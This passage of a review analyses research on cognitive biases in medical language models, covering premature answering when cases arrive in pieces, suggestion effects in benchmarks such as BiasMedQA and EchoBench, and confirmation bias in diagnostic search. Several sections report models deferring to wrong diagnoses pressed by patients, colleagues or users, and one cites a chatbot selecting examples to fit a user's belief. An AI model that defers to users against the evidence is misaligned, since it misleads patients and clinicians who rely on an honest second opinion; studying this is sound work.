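Stopping early can make order matter even for a model that weighs evidence perfectly. Suppose a model starts with even odds of a disease and names it once the probability reaches 90%. Two findings each multiply the odds by 4, and another divides them by 4. If the two supporting findings come first, the probability rises to 80% and then 94%, so the model names the disease before it receives the contrary finding. If the contrary finding comes first, the probability goes to 20%, 50% and 80%, and the model waits for more evidence. Bayes' rule gives 80% after all three findings in either order. The order affects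 the diagnosis only because the model stops early, so the effect is premature answering rather than primacy.

Psychiatry is a natural setting for studying the order of evidence, because the evidence comes mostly from interviews that build up over time. In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,048 notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital, translated into English. The models received each note either whole or in up to five sections, starting with the presenting symptoms. Psychiatrists had marked the earliest section at which the evidence justified a diagnosis. When the notes came in sections, the models made most diagnoses before that point, and accuracy was lower than with whole notes. Gemini 2.5 Flash was the most accurate model with whole notes, but its accuracy also fell the most when it received them in sections.

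This result is partly due to the instructions. In the condition where most diagnoses were premature, the prompt asked for a psychiatric diagnosis at every step, and giving one ended the case. A model that followed its instructions would stop at the first section. When the instructions were to diagnose only if the evidence was sufficient, premature diagnoses became less common but missed diagnoses more common. Presacan and colleagues never changed the order of the sections, so their experiment shows only premature answering.

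A different design can separate the effect of answering early from the effect of receiving a case in pieces. In *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) split 1,035 cases into short statements and revealed them one at a time to 11 models. In some runs, the question came first, with an instruction to wait until there was enough information. In others, it came at the end. On the largest set of cases, GPT-5-mini got 95.5% right with the whole case at once and 95.0% with the case in pieces and the question at the end, so receiving the case in pieces barely lowered its accuracy. With the question first, only 76.5% of its first answers were right, but it could revise them, and 94.8% of its final answers were right.

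Other models recovered less well. Med42-v2-70B, a medical model, guessed before seeing any clinical facts in 99.9% of cases. Its accuracy rose from 38.5% for first answers to 68.3% for final answers, but was 79.0% when the question came at the end. This gap of almost 11 points suggests that the early guesses had a lasting effect, which fits the definition of anchoring better than anything in the triage study. Seeing the answer options earlier may also have contributed to the gap.

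Fang and colleagues then tested whether laboratory results prompt early answers by moving the results to turn 2, 5 or 10 of ten-turn cases. GPT-5-mini gave its first answer as soon as it saw the results in 75.0%, 13.9% and 8.3% of cases respectively. These percentages fit 27, 5 and 3 cases out of 36. When the results came at turn 2, the model gave its first answer immediately in 88.0% of cases for diseases that doctors diagnose largely from laboratory tests, compared with 45.5% for other diseases.

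This contrast exaggerates the effect of laboratory results, because a model can give only one first answer per case. GPT-5-mini eventually answered almost every case, so the 8.3% mostly reflects how many cases were still unanswered at turn 10. A fairer measure would be the share of still-unanswered cases that the model answered when the results arrived. Even so, the model gave its first answers earlier when the results came earlier, which is evidence that the results prompted them.

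Answering earlier did not consistently make the answers worse. The percentages of correct answers, with the laboratory results early, in the middle and late, were:

| | First answer, question at the start | Answer, question at the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 76.8 / 77.6 / 77.1 | 96.3 / 95.9 / 95.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5 / 75.6 / 69.1 | 93.5 / 90.2 / 92.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.2 / 49.8 / 50.2 | 59.0 / 59.4 / 58.6 |
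| MedGemma-27B | 58.2 / 61.9 / 59.0 | 77.1 / 77.5 / 79.9 |

When the question came at the end, the models had every fact before they answered, so those scores test the effect of order. Moving the laboratory results changed accuracy by at most 3.3 points, and no position was best for all four models. These results show no sign of a general primacy or recency effect.

According to the abstract, keeping important evidence for later turns prevents an accuracy drop of up to 23.3%. That figure matches the difference between Claude's accuracy scores of 69.1% and 92.4%, both from runs with the laboratory results at the end. It therefore appears to reflect when the question was asked, not where the results were placed.

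An early answer is premature if it comes before the evidence is sufficient. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) marked where the evidence became sufficient in 1,050 published cases, each with ten candidate diagnoses. They defined this point as the first finding at which the evidence ruled out all but one candidate. Three AI models had to agree on its position, and reviewers with medical backgrounds judged the marking accurate in 94% of a sample of 200 cases. On average, this point came at about the 21st of 26 findings.

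Nine models received the findings one by one and could wait or give a final diagnosis. Qwen3-8B answered too soon in 99.1% of cases, while larger and newer models did so less often. The researchers then reran the cases that each model had answered too soon, blocking any diagnosis until the evidence was sufficient. Accuracy on those cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points, depending on the model. Because the cases were the same with and without the block, the increase is good evidence that answering early caused many of the errors.

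Feng and colleagues also shuffled the findings that came before the sufficient point and left the rest in place. Between 29.0% and 52.9% of outcomes changed, depending on the model. An outcome counted as changed if the model gave a different diagnosis or answered in only one of the two orders. But when a model waited until the evidence was sufficient in both orders, it gave the ten candidates almost the same probabilities in both. The average Jensen–Shannon divergence was between 0.009 and 0.044, on a scale from 0 for identical sets of probabilities to 0.69 for sets with no overlap.

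Early stopping would produce this pattern. Order had little effect on how the models judged the full evidence, but a large effect on whether they waited to see it. The comparison of probabilities covers only the runs in which the model waited, so order may have affected its judgement more in the other runs. Some of the changed outcomes may also reflect general instability in the models' responses. When the researchers inserted either a repeated finding or irrelevant text, neither of which added information, the model's next response differed between the two in 5.5% to 34.4% of comparisons.

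Feng and colleagues report how often outcomes changed, but not whether early or late findings gained influence. None of the five studies shows the recency effect that Bergus and Chapman found in physicians. The studies also do not establish a general primacy effect, and the clearest evidence for one is still GPT-4's answers to a single vignette about coughing up blood.

Waiting too long can also make outcomes depend on order. Claude Opus 4.8 answered too soon in only 11.3% of cases, but it never answered in 59.8%, and shuffling changed 44.5% of its outcomes. Feng and colleagues then added a control program that gives the model notes on how to tell similar diseases apart and releases a diagnosis only after a separate check of the evidence for it. With this program, shuffling changed 2.9% of Claude's outcomes, and Claude left 8.4% of cases unanswered.

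## Suggested diagnoses: recent patients, self-diagnosis and confident colleagues

Shuffling the findings of a case leaves its content alone. Most tests of suggestion add something instead. A researcher takes an exam question with a known answer and inserts a sentence that favours a wrong one. The question might describe a patient with a pulmonary embolism, for example, and the sentence might report that a colleague is confident it is pneumonia. The model answers many such questions with and without the sentence, and the researcher calculates:

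loss = accuracy without the sentence − accuracy with the sentence

The known answers provide a firm standard for scoring, but the drop in accuracy is an imperfect measure of the suggestion's influence. If a model would have been wrong anyway and switches to the suggested wrong answer, its accuracy stays the same. Researchers can detect these switches by counting answers that match the suggestion. An extra sentence could also lower accuracy just by cluttering the question, and researchers can measure that effect by adding a sentence that names no diagnosis.

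### Seven sentences in a licensing exam

The best-known test of this kind is BiasMedQA, which Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues (2024) describe in *Evaluation and mitigation of cognitive biases in medical language models*. They gave six models 1,273 questions based on the US medical licensing exam, with and without each of seven added sentences. Each added sentence named a wrong answer and was meant to imitate one clinical bias. The recency sentence began "Recently, there was a patient with similar symptoms that you diagnosed with", and the confirmation sentence began "You were previously confident that the correct answer is". In the other five, the patient was convinced of the wrong answer, doctors gave it most often, colleagues believed it, the hospital had been "using" it for ten years, or people from the patient's cultural background commonly treated it with herbal remedies.

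The preprint, *Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (2024), gives the percentages of correct answers for each model:

| | No suggestion | Recent patient | Earlier confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 72.7 | 67.9 | 72.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 51.8 | 45.5 | 49.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.7 | 33.3 | 40.7 |
| PaLM 2 | 42.9 | 23.2 | 31.8 |
| Llama 2 70B | 35.7 | 14.1 | 17.7 |
| PMC Llama 13B | 33.4 | 24.7 | 25.0 |

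On average, the recency sentence reduced accuracy by 12.9 percentage points and the confirmation sentence by 8.1. The summary figure of a 10% to 26% reduction matches the range of the models' largest losses from any of the seven sentences, from 10.2 points for GPT-4 to 26.2 for PaLM 2, rather than their average losses. GPT-4's average loss was only 5.4 points. The paper gives an average loss of 24.9% for the sentence about colleagues, but the preprint's table implies 17.7 points, slightly less than the 18.2 for the sentence about what doctors most frequently diagnose.

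These models are now several generations old. They also had to reply with a single letter, so the results may not carry over to reasoning models.

Schmidgall and colleagues tried three remedies: a short warning about the bias, an example of a model wrongly following a suggestion, and that example plus one of a model correctly rejecting a suggestion. With the recency sentence, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 67.9% to 70.9%, 74.2% and 76.4% respectively. The examples also helped GPT-4 when there was no suggestion, but its score with both examples was then 75.7%, so they removed the effect of the recent patient completely. They also cut GPT-4's average loss across all seven sentences from 5.4 points to 0.8. But Llama 2's average accuracy with the suggestions fell from about 16% to 12%.

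GPT-4 may have improved by learning to avoid whichever option the sentence named, rather than by judging better. A model could score well that way because the suggestion was wrong in both examples and in every test question. In a clinic, the same rule would make it reject correct suggestions too.

### A recent patient or a hint?

The physicians in Ly's study had actually seen a recent patient with an embolism, and nobody told them to consider that patient when they assessed the next one. The BiasMedQA sentence adds a fictional recent patient to the prompt, so the model reads about that patient just as it has to decide. The model is told only that the two patients had similar symptoms, with no details that would let it compare them.

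The sentence seems to work largely as a hint. Averaged over the six models, the loss was 12.9 points for the recent patient, 12.8 for the herbal remedies, 12.1 for the patient's self-diagnosis and 11.8 for the hospital's habits. These sentences have little in common except that they name the same kind of wrong answer. The one about the hospital does not make sense when that answer is a disease, since a hospital cannot "use" appendicitis. Individual models varied more, but the similar averages are hard to explain unless naming the option causes much of the loss. The content also mattered, because the loss was about 18 points for each of the two sentences about what other doctors think, which would also be the strongest evidence if they were true.

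Giving the model a whole earlier case tests recency bias more faithfully. When Schmidt and colleagues did this, GPT-4's accuracy did not change. This is compatible with the 4.8 percentage points it lost in BiasMedQA, because a loss of that size would be only about half a patient in their sample of twelve.

A researcher could separate the two explanations by testing three additions to the same question: a full case similar to the new patient's, a full case of the same disease with different symptoms, and a remark that the hospital held a lecture on the disease that morning. If all three lowered accuracy equally, mentioning the disease would be enough to explain the effect. If only the similar case lowered accuracy, the effect would be much closer to the one seen in the residents.

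### Confident colleagues

A colleague's stated opinion had a much larger effect in a 2026 study by Nicholas Dietrich and colleagues at the University of Toronto. According to RSNA's *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, they gave ten models 400 questions in the style of a radiology board exam. Five were reasoning models. Half of the questions were text only and half included an image, and each had one correct and three incorrect answers. The average percentages of correct answers were:

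| Addition to the prompt | Text only | Text and image |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.8 | 59.5 |
| A confident, expert-like statement | 63.7 | 14.6 |
| A suggestion that the more sophisticated answer is better | 74.7 | 15.1 |
| A striking but misleading fact | 80.4 | 19.9 |

A model that ignored the image and the question and picked at random would get about 25% right. The scores on image questions were lower than that with all three additions, so the models were not simply confused into guessing. Something was drawing their answers away from the correct option. The size of this pull can be estimated by supposing that a model adopts a suggested wrong answer on a share *f* of the questions and answers the rest as well as before. Then:

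(1 − f) × 59.5% = 14.6%

This gives *f* = 75%, and the same calculation for the text questions gives 25%. Both figures are only illustrative, because refusals would also produce scores below 25% if the researchers marked them wrong. A count of which wrong options the models chose would show whether refusals lowered the scores.

A score below chance is possible only because the experimenter knows the right answer and steers the model away from it. Real colleagues are usually right. Suppose a radiologist is correct in 90% of cases, and the model follows the radiologist's opinion 75% of the time and is right in 59.5% of the remaining cases. The model's overall accuracy would rise from 59.5% to about 82%. But the radiologist was already right in 90% of cases and wanted a second opinion to catch the errors in the other 10%. If those cases are no harder for the model than the rest, it would get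 only 15% of them right, compared with about 60% if it hadn't been told the radiologist's opinion. It therefore makes sense to ask the model first and tell it the preliminary diagnosis afterwards, if at all.

Dietrich and colleagues also tried two remedies. In the first, they told the model to identify and disregard misleading cues before answering, which raised accuracy by 5.6 points on text questions and 15.8 on image questions. In the second, they showed the model one example of a misleading prompt that had led to a wrong answer, which raised accuracy by 4.0 and 24.9 points respectively. Neither remedy restored the original accuracy. On image questions, adding the larger gain to the highest of the three scores with misleading cues gives only 44.8%.

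Different kinds of authority do not have the same effect. Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *EchoBench*, gave 2,122 medical images to 24 models that accept both images and text. The prompts came from an imaginary patient, medical student or physician who favoured a wrong diagnosis for one of nine reasons. The table shows how often four of the models gave the user's wrong answer, in percent:

| Reason the user gave | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
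|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion or experience of a friend or relative | 37.8 | 51.6 | 48.7 | 49.6 |
| Physician's confidence in their own judgement | 41.6 | 46.4 | 50.3 | 56.8 |
| Physician's recent similar case | 45.3 | 60.3 | 62.5 | 58.8 |
| Authority figure, cited by a student | 53.6 | 62.7 | 67.1 | 67.3 |

For these four models, the opinion of a senior physician or professor had more effect than a relative's. But a physician's own confidence had less effect than a recent case in all four, and for GPT-4o it had the least effect of the nine reasons. These results only partly support Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that models are especially susceptible to authority, including overconfident physicians.

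The percentages exaggerate how much the suggestions changed the answers, because they include wrong answers that a model would have given anyway. Claude was wrong about 43.3% of the images without any suggestion. If all of those errors matched the user's answer, the suggestions added only 2.7 points to reach its average rate of 46.0%. If the errors were spread evenly over three wrong options, the suggestions added about 32 points. Yuan and colleagues also kept only prompts that had worked in preliminary trials, so ordinary remarks would probably have less effect. Differences within a column are more trustworthy than the overall level, since a model's errors without a suggestion should match the answer suggested by each kind of prompt about equally often.

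Models matched the user's wrong answer more often in medical specialties where their own accuracy was lower. This pattern may help explain why misleading prompts hurt performance more on image questions in the Toronto study. It isn't necessarily a fault, because someone who is unsure has good reason to give more weight to another person's opinion.

### Patients who have diagnosed themselves

Patients who believe they have a particular illness may dwell on the symptoms that fit it and keep returning to it when the doctor suggests something else. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, by Zuo, Wan and Wang, tested this with the same 1,273 exam questions as BiasMedQA. GPT-4o-Mini played the patient. In the standard version, it gave a balanced account of the case. In the biased version, it favoured a wrong answer throughout and emphasised whatever supported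 it, though it was still supposed to include the contrary facts. The model under test never saw the question's description of the patient. It had three rounds of conversation to learn the facts, then chose a diagnosis or other answer from four options.

Zuo and colleagues then passed the same transcripts to a reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-mini, and let it choose the answer instead. The table gives the percentages correct with standard and biased patients, and the loss in points:

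| Model that talked to the patient | It answered | o1-mini answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82.3 → 73.8 (8.5) | 85.2 → 72.8 (12.4) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 72.8 → 65.8 (7.0) | 81.0 → 75.5 (5.5) |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 69.5 → 47.5 (22.0) | 77.8 → 67.2 (10.6) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 → 48.5 (19.5) | 78.5 → 67.3 (11.2) |
| ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.0 → 25.0 (39.0) | 78.5 → 63.7 (14.8) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 61.3 → 35.5 (25.8) | 78.3 → 65.8 (12.5) |

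ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo gave the patient's favoured answer about 61% of the time, which accounts for 81.0% of its errors. It was therefore not guessing, although its accuracy of 25.0% is what guessing would produce. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the patient's answer only about 16% of the time. The models might have given some of these answers without deferring to the patient, because the researchers chose the most plausible of the three wrong options as the patient's suggestion.

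Setting the temperature to zero, so that the model always takes the most probable answer, did not help. Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B lost another 13.3 points with biased patients. The patient's account may have already made the wrong answer the most probable one, while random draws would sometimes pick another. Three kinds of cautionary prompt also had limited effects. The best one told models to consider all relevant medical aspects and raised scores by 2.5 to 5.5 points.

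The researchers calculated that the second model, o1-mini, recovered 90% to 140% of the lost accuracy for every model except GPT-4o. The figure can exceed 100% because o1-mini was better at answering the questions in general, including with standard patients. A fairer comparison is between o1-mini's own scores with standard and biased patients for the same conversational model. Its accuracy was still 5.5 to 14.8 points lower with biased patients. That drop is less than half of the original loss for ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, but larger than the original loss for GPT-4o.

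When o1-mini handled the whole consultation, its accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 85.1%, so the transcripts probably caused much of the remaining loss. Zuo and colleagues suggest that weaker models reinforce the patient's account while taking the history, which leaves the second model with a distorted record. Adding a careful model only at the end may therefore be too late.

This experiment changes what the patient emphasises as well as what they believe, so it can't show how much the belief alone contributes. Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *The Patient Is Always Right?*, kept the clinical facts fixed. They gave nine models 1,391 cases written in the first person and asked each for a ranked list of five diagnoses. A simulated patient then pressed the same belief in three further messages without adding any symptoms or test results. The patient believed they had either the correct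 diagnosis, a close alternative, an unrelated disease, a problem in an unrelated organ, or a disease the researchers had made up.

The models moved a close but wrong alternative to the top of the list in 32.1% of conversations. The most recent commercial models did so less often, Claude Sonnet 5 in 10.7% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. Gemma-3-27B put the invented disease first in 50.0% of conversations, Luna in 2.8% and Claude in none. The invented disease is the clearest test of undue deference, because a patient's insistence doesn't make it the most likely diagnosis, even if a model takes the unfamiliar name for a rare disease.

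Manoranjan and colleagues also included a patient who expressed mild doubt without naming an alternative. The leading diagnosis changed in 65.0% of these conversations, more often than for most of the patients who did name one. In most models, few diagnoses changed when the patient only asked a clarifying question. Much of the apparent adoption of patients' beliefs may therefore begin with the model abandoning its original diagnosis when the patient objects. Counting only adopted beliefs also understates how often the original diagnosis is lost. Luna adopted the close alternative in 15.7% of conversations but changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5%, usually to one that neither the model nor the patient had put first.

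Claude and Luna still lost about 12 points of accuracy on the exam-based cases when the patient pressed for a close alternative diagnosis. Both ran without their reasoning modes, and the simulated patient applied three rounds of pressure, which may be more than most real patients would. But even one objection without a reason changes what a model would tell many patients, and a test with a single question and answer would miss this.

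### When following a suggestion is an error

A doctor who hears that an experienced colleague suspects an embolism should usually take the possibility more seriously. The colleague's opinion is evidence, and a likelihood ratio measures its strength, as with any other finding. If the colleague suspects an embolism in 80% of patients who have one and 10% of those who do not, the ratio is 8. Suppose a model had put the probability of an embolism at 20%. After hearing the colleague's opinion, it should raise the odds from 1:4 to 2:1, a probability of about 67%, and agree. If it had started at 2%, the probability should rise only to about 14%, and agreeing would be a mistake.

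The ratio also depends on what the model already knows. As with the relative's remark in triage, a colleague's opinion adds less if it rests only on facts already in the prompt. It can still help a model that misreads some cases, because the colleague may have understood them better. Radiologists face the same difficulty when they read an earlier report before looking at a scan. The earlier interpretation may be correct, but the review *Errors, discrepancies and underlying bias in radiology with case examples* counts its influence on the next one as a source of bias.

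So a loss of accuracy shows that a suggestion had influence, but not that the influence was excessive. The suggestions in these experiments were wrong by design, and the model had no access to that information. *BASIL* (2025) addresses this problem by comparing a model's probabilities with those Bayes' rule requires. Deferring to the user increased the error when a model had already reacted too strongly to the evidence. It usually reduced the error when the model had reacted too weakly, because the user's opinion happened to push it in the right direction, so the improved score concealed poor use of the evidence.

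Models respond to the apparent quality of a source. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, gave four recent models general knowledge questions and attributed the same wrong answer to different sources. Experts, reference works and lookup tools swayed the models more than users did, and sources described as having a better record had more influence. When the user and a more credible source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer switched to the source's more often than to the user's. But models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party, which is harder to justify.

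The experiment also tested whether the model agrees more when it expects the user to read its answer. Some prompts said that the user would read it, and others that only an independent grader would. The user's wrong claim had about the same effect either way. The tendency to agree therefore does not seem to depend on who will read the answer, though training may still have produced it by rewarding agreement.

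A model that rarely defers to users may also ignore good evidence. Shapira and colleagues tested misleading suggestions, as well as correct suggestions on questions that the models had initially got wrong. Across both kinds, Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 78%. When a reliable source made the suggestion, the figures were 27% and 98%. Opus would do much better than Sonnet in a test that used only wrong suggestions, but partly because it is less likely to change its answer at all. The researchers also reduced deference to users in two small open models by setting 1,000 weights (the stored numbers that determine a model's output) to zero. The models then accepted fewer corrections from reliable sources too.

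This trade-off between resisting wrong suggestions and accepting right ones may be avoidable. In EchoBench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched users' wrong answers least often of the eight commercial models, yet it corrected 91.2% of its own errors when a hint contained the right answer, compared with 17.4% for GPT-4.1. The two tasks used different prompts, so the comparison between them is loose.

*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses a design that would work well in medicine. After the model answers, the user either proposes a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure, or supplies a reference note with real evidence. In another version, the user presents the content of the note as their own opinion. A good model should resist the unsupported challenge but accept the evidence, whether it comes as a note or as the user's opinion. In a medical version, the note could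 be a test result that rules out the model's first diagnosis.

Deference to the user, which AI researchers usually call sycophancy, also differs from confirmation bias. Deference means adopting a diagnosis because the person asking favours it. Confirmation bias means seeking or weighing evidence in a way that favours a diagnosis one already has in mind. The confirmation sentence in BiasMedQA tells the model that it was confident earlier, although it had not yet answered, and gives it no opportunity to ask for more information, so it does not test how the model seeks or weighs evidence. GPT-4's loss of only 0.2 points is therefore not evidence that it was free of confirmation bias.

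The two can also occur together. In Zuo and colleagues' consultations, the simulated patient showed something like confirmation bias by stressing the symptoms that fitted their belief, and the model deferred to them. The model might then have shown confirmation bias of its own by asking mostly about symptoms that fitted the same belief. The researchers scored only the final answers, so their results cannot separate these steps.

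A chatbot's deference can mislead even a patient who has no confirmation bias. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows this for a chatbot that selects examples to fit the user's belief. A perfectly rational user who takes the examples for a fair sample will become more confident without getting closer to the truth. Simple agreement can also mislead. Suppose a patient thinks there is a 50% chance they have a particular disease, and assumes that a chatbot agrees with correct self-diagnoses four times as often as with wrong ones. If it agrees, a rational patient will raise the estimate to 80%. But if the chatbot agrees with everyone, its agreement is not evidence, and the estimate should have stayed at 50%.

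Researchers can separate deference from confirmation bias in a model by attributing the same diagnosis to the user, to an absent colleague and to the model's own earlier answer. If the diagnosis influences the model more when it comes from the user, that would point to deference. To find confirmation bias, researchers need to record which questions the model asks next, which tests it orders, and how much a contrary result changes its probabilities.

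## Confirmation bias toward the model's own first diagnosis

Confirmation bias, in the strict sense, occurs when a model's own diagnosis skews its search for evidence or its interpretation of that evidence. A diagnosis proposed by a user can have the same effect, but the bias is then hard to distinguish from deference to the user.

A model's first diagnosis is not new evidence about the patient, because it rests on facts the model already had. It should therefore make no difference to the final judgement:

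P(disease | facts, first diagnosis) = P(disease | facts)

### A consultation with two tests

Suppose a woman has a cough, a fever and shortness of breath. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that she has either pneumonia or a pulmonary embolism, and that the model's first diagnosis is pneumonia, with a probability of 70%. It can order a blood test for inflammation or a scan of the arteries in her lungs. The figures are invented:

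| | Positive in pneumonia | Positive in embolism | Pneumonia after a positive result | Pneumonia after a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test for inflammation | 90% | 80% | 72% | 54% |
| Scan for a clot | 5% | 90% | 11% | 96% |

Pneumonia remains the more likely disease whatever the blood test shows, so the test cannot change the diagnosis. However, it will come back positive 87% of the time, which will look like support for pneumonia. A model that relied on the blood test would correctly diagnose 70% of such patients, compared with 93.5% for a model that ordered the scan and followed the result.

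Confirmation bias could affect which test the model orders or how it interprets the result. The model might order only the blood test because inflammation fits pneumonia. Or it might order the scan, see a clot, and dismiss it as a flaw in the image, leaving the probability of pneumonia at 60% when it should fall to 11%. Choosing the blood test once is weak evidence of bias, since the test is cheap and a doctor might want it anyway. Stronger evidence would be the model repeatedly passing over tests that could refute its current diagnosis, across many cases and whichever diagnosis it favours.

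### Interpreting oncology notes

Kenaston, Ayub and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive bias in LLM reasoning compromises interpretation of clinical oncology notes*, looked for biased interpretation in real patient records. They asked an early version of GPT-4 to reason step by step about 40 notes on breast or pancreatic cancer, and used the 600 answers to develop a classification of errors. They then applied it to 822 more answers about 24 prostate cancer notes. Two annotators looked for the first unsound step in each answer.

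GPT-4 made an error in 23.1% of its interpretations. The annotators attributed 85.4% of these errors, or about one interpretation in five, to faulty reasoning, and most of the rest to misunderstanding the question or the text. Confirmation bias was the most common specific label in the first set, at 25.2% of errors. It reached 31.6% in the prostate questions that required some analysis.

The label covers more than confirmation bias. Annotators applied it when the model skipped a step needed to check that a piece of information was appropriate for the answer. For example, it would fit a model that reported a drug the patient stopped taking last year as current treatment without checking, even though the model had no hypothesis to confirm. Most questions in the first set required GPT-4 to find information in the note, so it had little reason to form a diagnosis. The annotators agreed closely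 with each other, but they could have done so even if the label was too broad.

Among 487 recommendations about prostate cancer, those with reasoning errors departed from US treatment guidelines more often, and reviewers rated them worse for patients. Errors labelled as confirmation bias, anchoring or omission were disproportionately common in the potentially harmful recommendations. Kenaston and colleagues did not give the same notes to clinicians, so their results cannot show whether GPT-4 made such errors more often than a doctor would.

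### Asking for evidence in haematology

Haematology is a good setting for studying how models search for information, because treatment for a blood cancer often depends on genetic results that someone has to request. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 difficult cases and gave them to 32 models. Each case had three rounds: a first outpatient visit, a hospital admission and long-term treatment planning. In each round, a model could request one item at a time, such as a biopsy report, or stop and give its diagnosis and treatment plan. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 68.1%.

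The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds, but only 25.7% in the third. Several requested only one or two items in that round and left genetic results unread. Models that obtained more information also scored higher overall (a correlation of 0.69), though this may be because stronger models do both better.

These figures show how much evidence the models requested, but confirmation bias concerns which evidence they requested. A model that requests only two items, both of which could overturn its diagnosis, has searched too little but not in a biased way. Mendel and colleagues could identify biased searches in psychiatrists because they had sorted every item beforehand by the diagnosis it supported. The items in the haematology cases would need to be sorted the same way to identify biased searches by the models.

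Of 323 first-round diagnoses that were wrong or only partly right, 212 (65.6%) were still wrong or partly right in the third round. The models differed widely, though the numbers were small. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its first-round mistakes, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14. Correct diagnoses persisted 49.2% of the time, so incorrect ones persisted at about 1.3 times the rate of correct ones, not at nearly twice the rate, as Braitsch and colleagues write.

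The required answer became more specific as each case went on, so much of this persistence is not fixation on the wrong disease. In one case, the models first diagnosed myelodysplastic syndrome, a bone marrow disorder that can turn into leukaemia. When the evidence changed, they correctly switched to acute myeloid leukaemia, which a model fixed on its first diagnosis would not have done. They still lost marks for leaving out the full genetic classification, and 26 of 29 initially correct diagnoses counted as having deteriorated.

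Braitsch and colleagues also had Claude Opus 4.6 look for biases in 1,008 stretches of written-out reasoning from 17 models. It found errors in only 8.8% of them. The three most common were ending the search at the first plausible explanation, accepting a diagnosis before verifying it, and anchoring. Confirmation bias, defined as selective attention to supporting evidence, was a separate category and was not among them. However, an automated rater may miss a lot. Three older models that Kenaston and colleagues tried as raters matched the human annotators on only 25% to 44% of the faulty answers, depending on the model and method.

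### Dropping alternatives in psychiatric interviews

Researchers can follow a model's hypothesis more closely by asking the model to state it after every exchange. Shin, Kang and colleagues (2026) did this in *DIPSY*, using interviews with 345 simulated psychiatric patients covering 23 disorders. The patients revealed a symptom only if the model asked about it. Before each new question, the model listed the disorders it was still considering, and the researchers compared this list with all the disorders the evidence so far allowed.

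They scored each list in two ways. Precision is the share of the listed disorders that the evidence allows, and recall is the share of the allowed disorders that appear on the list. If the evidence allows four disorders and the model lists two of them and nothing else, its precision is 100% and its recall 50%. The averages with GPT-5.6 Terra playing the patient were:

| | Precision | Recall | Exchanges per interview | Correct final diagnosis |
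|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 8.4 | 75.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.57 | 0.65 | 15.1 | 73.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.66 | 0.62 | 7.3 | 71.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.52 | 0.46 | 11.5 | 46.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.48 | 19.4 | 41.4% |

Four of the five models had higher precision than recall, which suggests that they tended to drop disorders too early. This could bias their search, because their later questions may not cover the disorders they dropped. However, dropping disorders early doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong diagnosis. Claude and Llama tied for the largest excess of precision over recall, but Claude was the most accurate of the five models and Llama the least.

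Shin and colleagues also scored the models' questions. A question earned credit if it helped distinguish between the disorders on the model's current list or checked a mandatory requirement for one of them. A model could therefore earn credit by repeatedly checking requirements for its leading diagnosis, so a high score does not rule out confirmation bias.

The interviews that ended in a wrong diagnosis with apparently sufficient evidence look more like confirmation bias. They made up 19% of Qwen's interviews and 30% of Llama's. Evidence counted as sufficient if the model had covered enough of the official criteria for the disorder it named, whether the patient confirmed or denied the symptoms. In these interviews, the model had evidently investigated the wrong disorder at some length.

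Confirmation bias is an unlikely explanation for Llama's results, because Llama kept many disorders on its list until late in the interview and used almost all of the 20 exchanges allowed. It is a more plausible explanation for Qwen, which settled on a diagnosis earlier and had the lowest recall. However, many psychiatric disorders share symptoms, so a model can gather good evidence for the wrong disorder without having favoured it from the start.

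### Narrowing the list too early

A differential diagnosis is the list of diseases that could explain a patient's symptoms. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages and chose a differential diagnosis, then tests, a final diagnosis and treatment. They often failed more than 80% of the questions about the differential diagnosis. Yet every model got more than 90% of the final diagnoses right once it had all the information, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities*, a statement from Mass General Brigham, the hospital group that led the study.

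Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle on single answers too soon, whereas clinicians keep several possibilities open. The failure rate is weak evidence for this. Each question asked the model to select every correct option, and an answer failed if it left out one correct disease or included one wrong one. An answer that listed too many diseases therefore failed too, although it is not a sign of narrowing. A model can also fail most questions while usually being right about each disease. If a question has ten options and a model judges each correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it will fail about 80% of the time (1 − 0.85¹⁰).

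The high scores for final diagnoses are also evidence against a strong confirmation bias. The models' earlier answers stayed in the prompt, so a model biased toward its first diagnosis could easily have repeated it. However, these were textbook cases, and the researchers supplied all the later evidence, so a biased search for evidence could not have lowered the scores. They also left optional reasoning modes off.

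### Fixation on familiar patterns

A first diagnosis may come from a familiar pattern in the case. Psychologists use the term "Einstellung effect" for cases where a habitual solution prevents someone from seeing a better one. This effect can produce the initial hypothesis, whereas confirmation bias operates after a hypothesis has formed.

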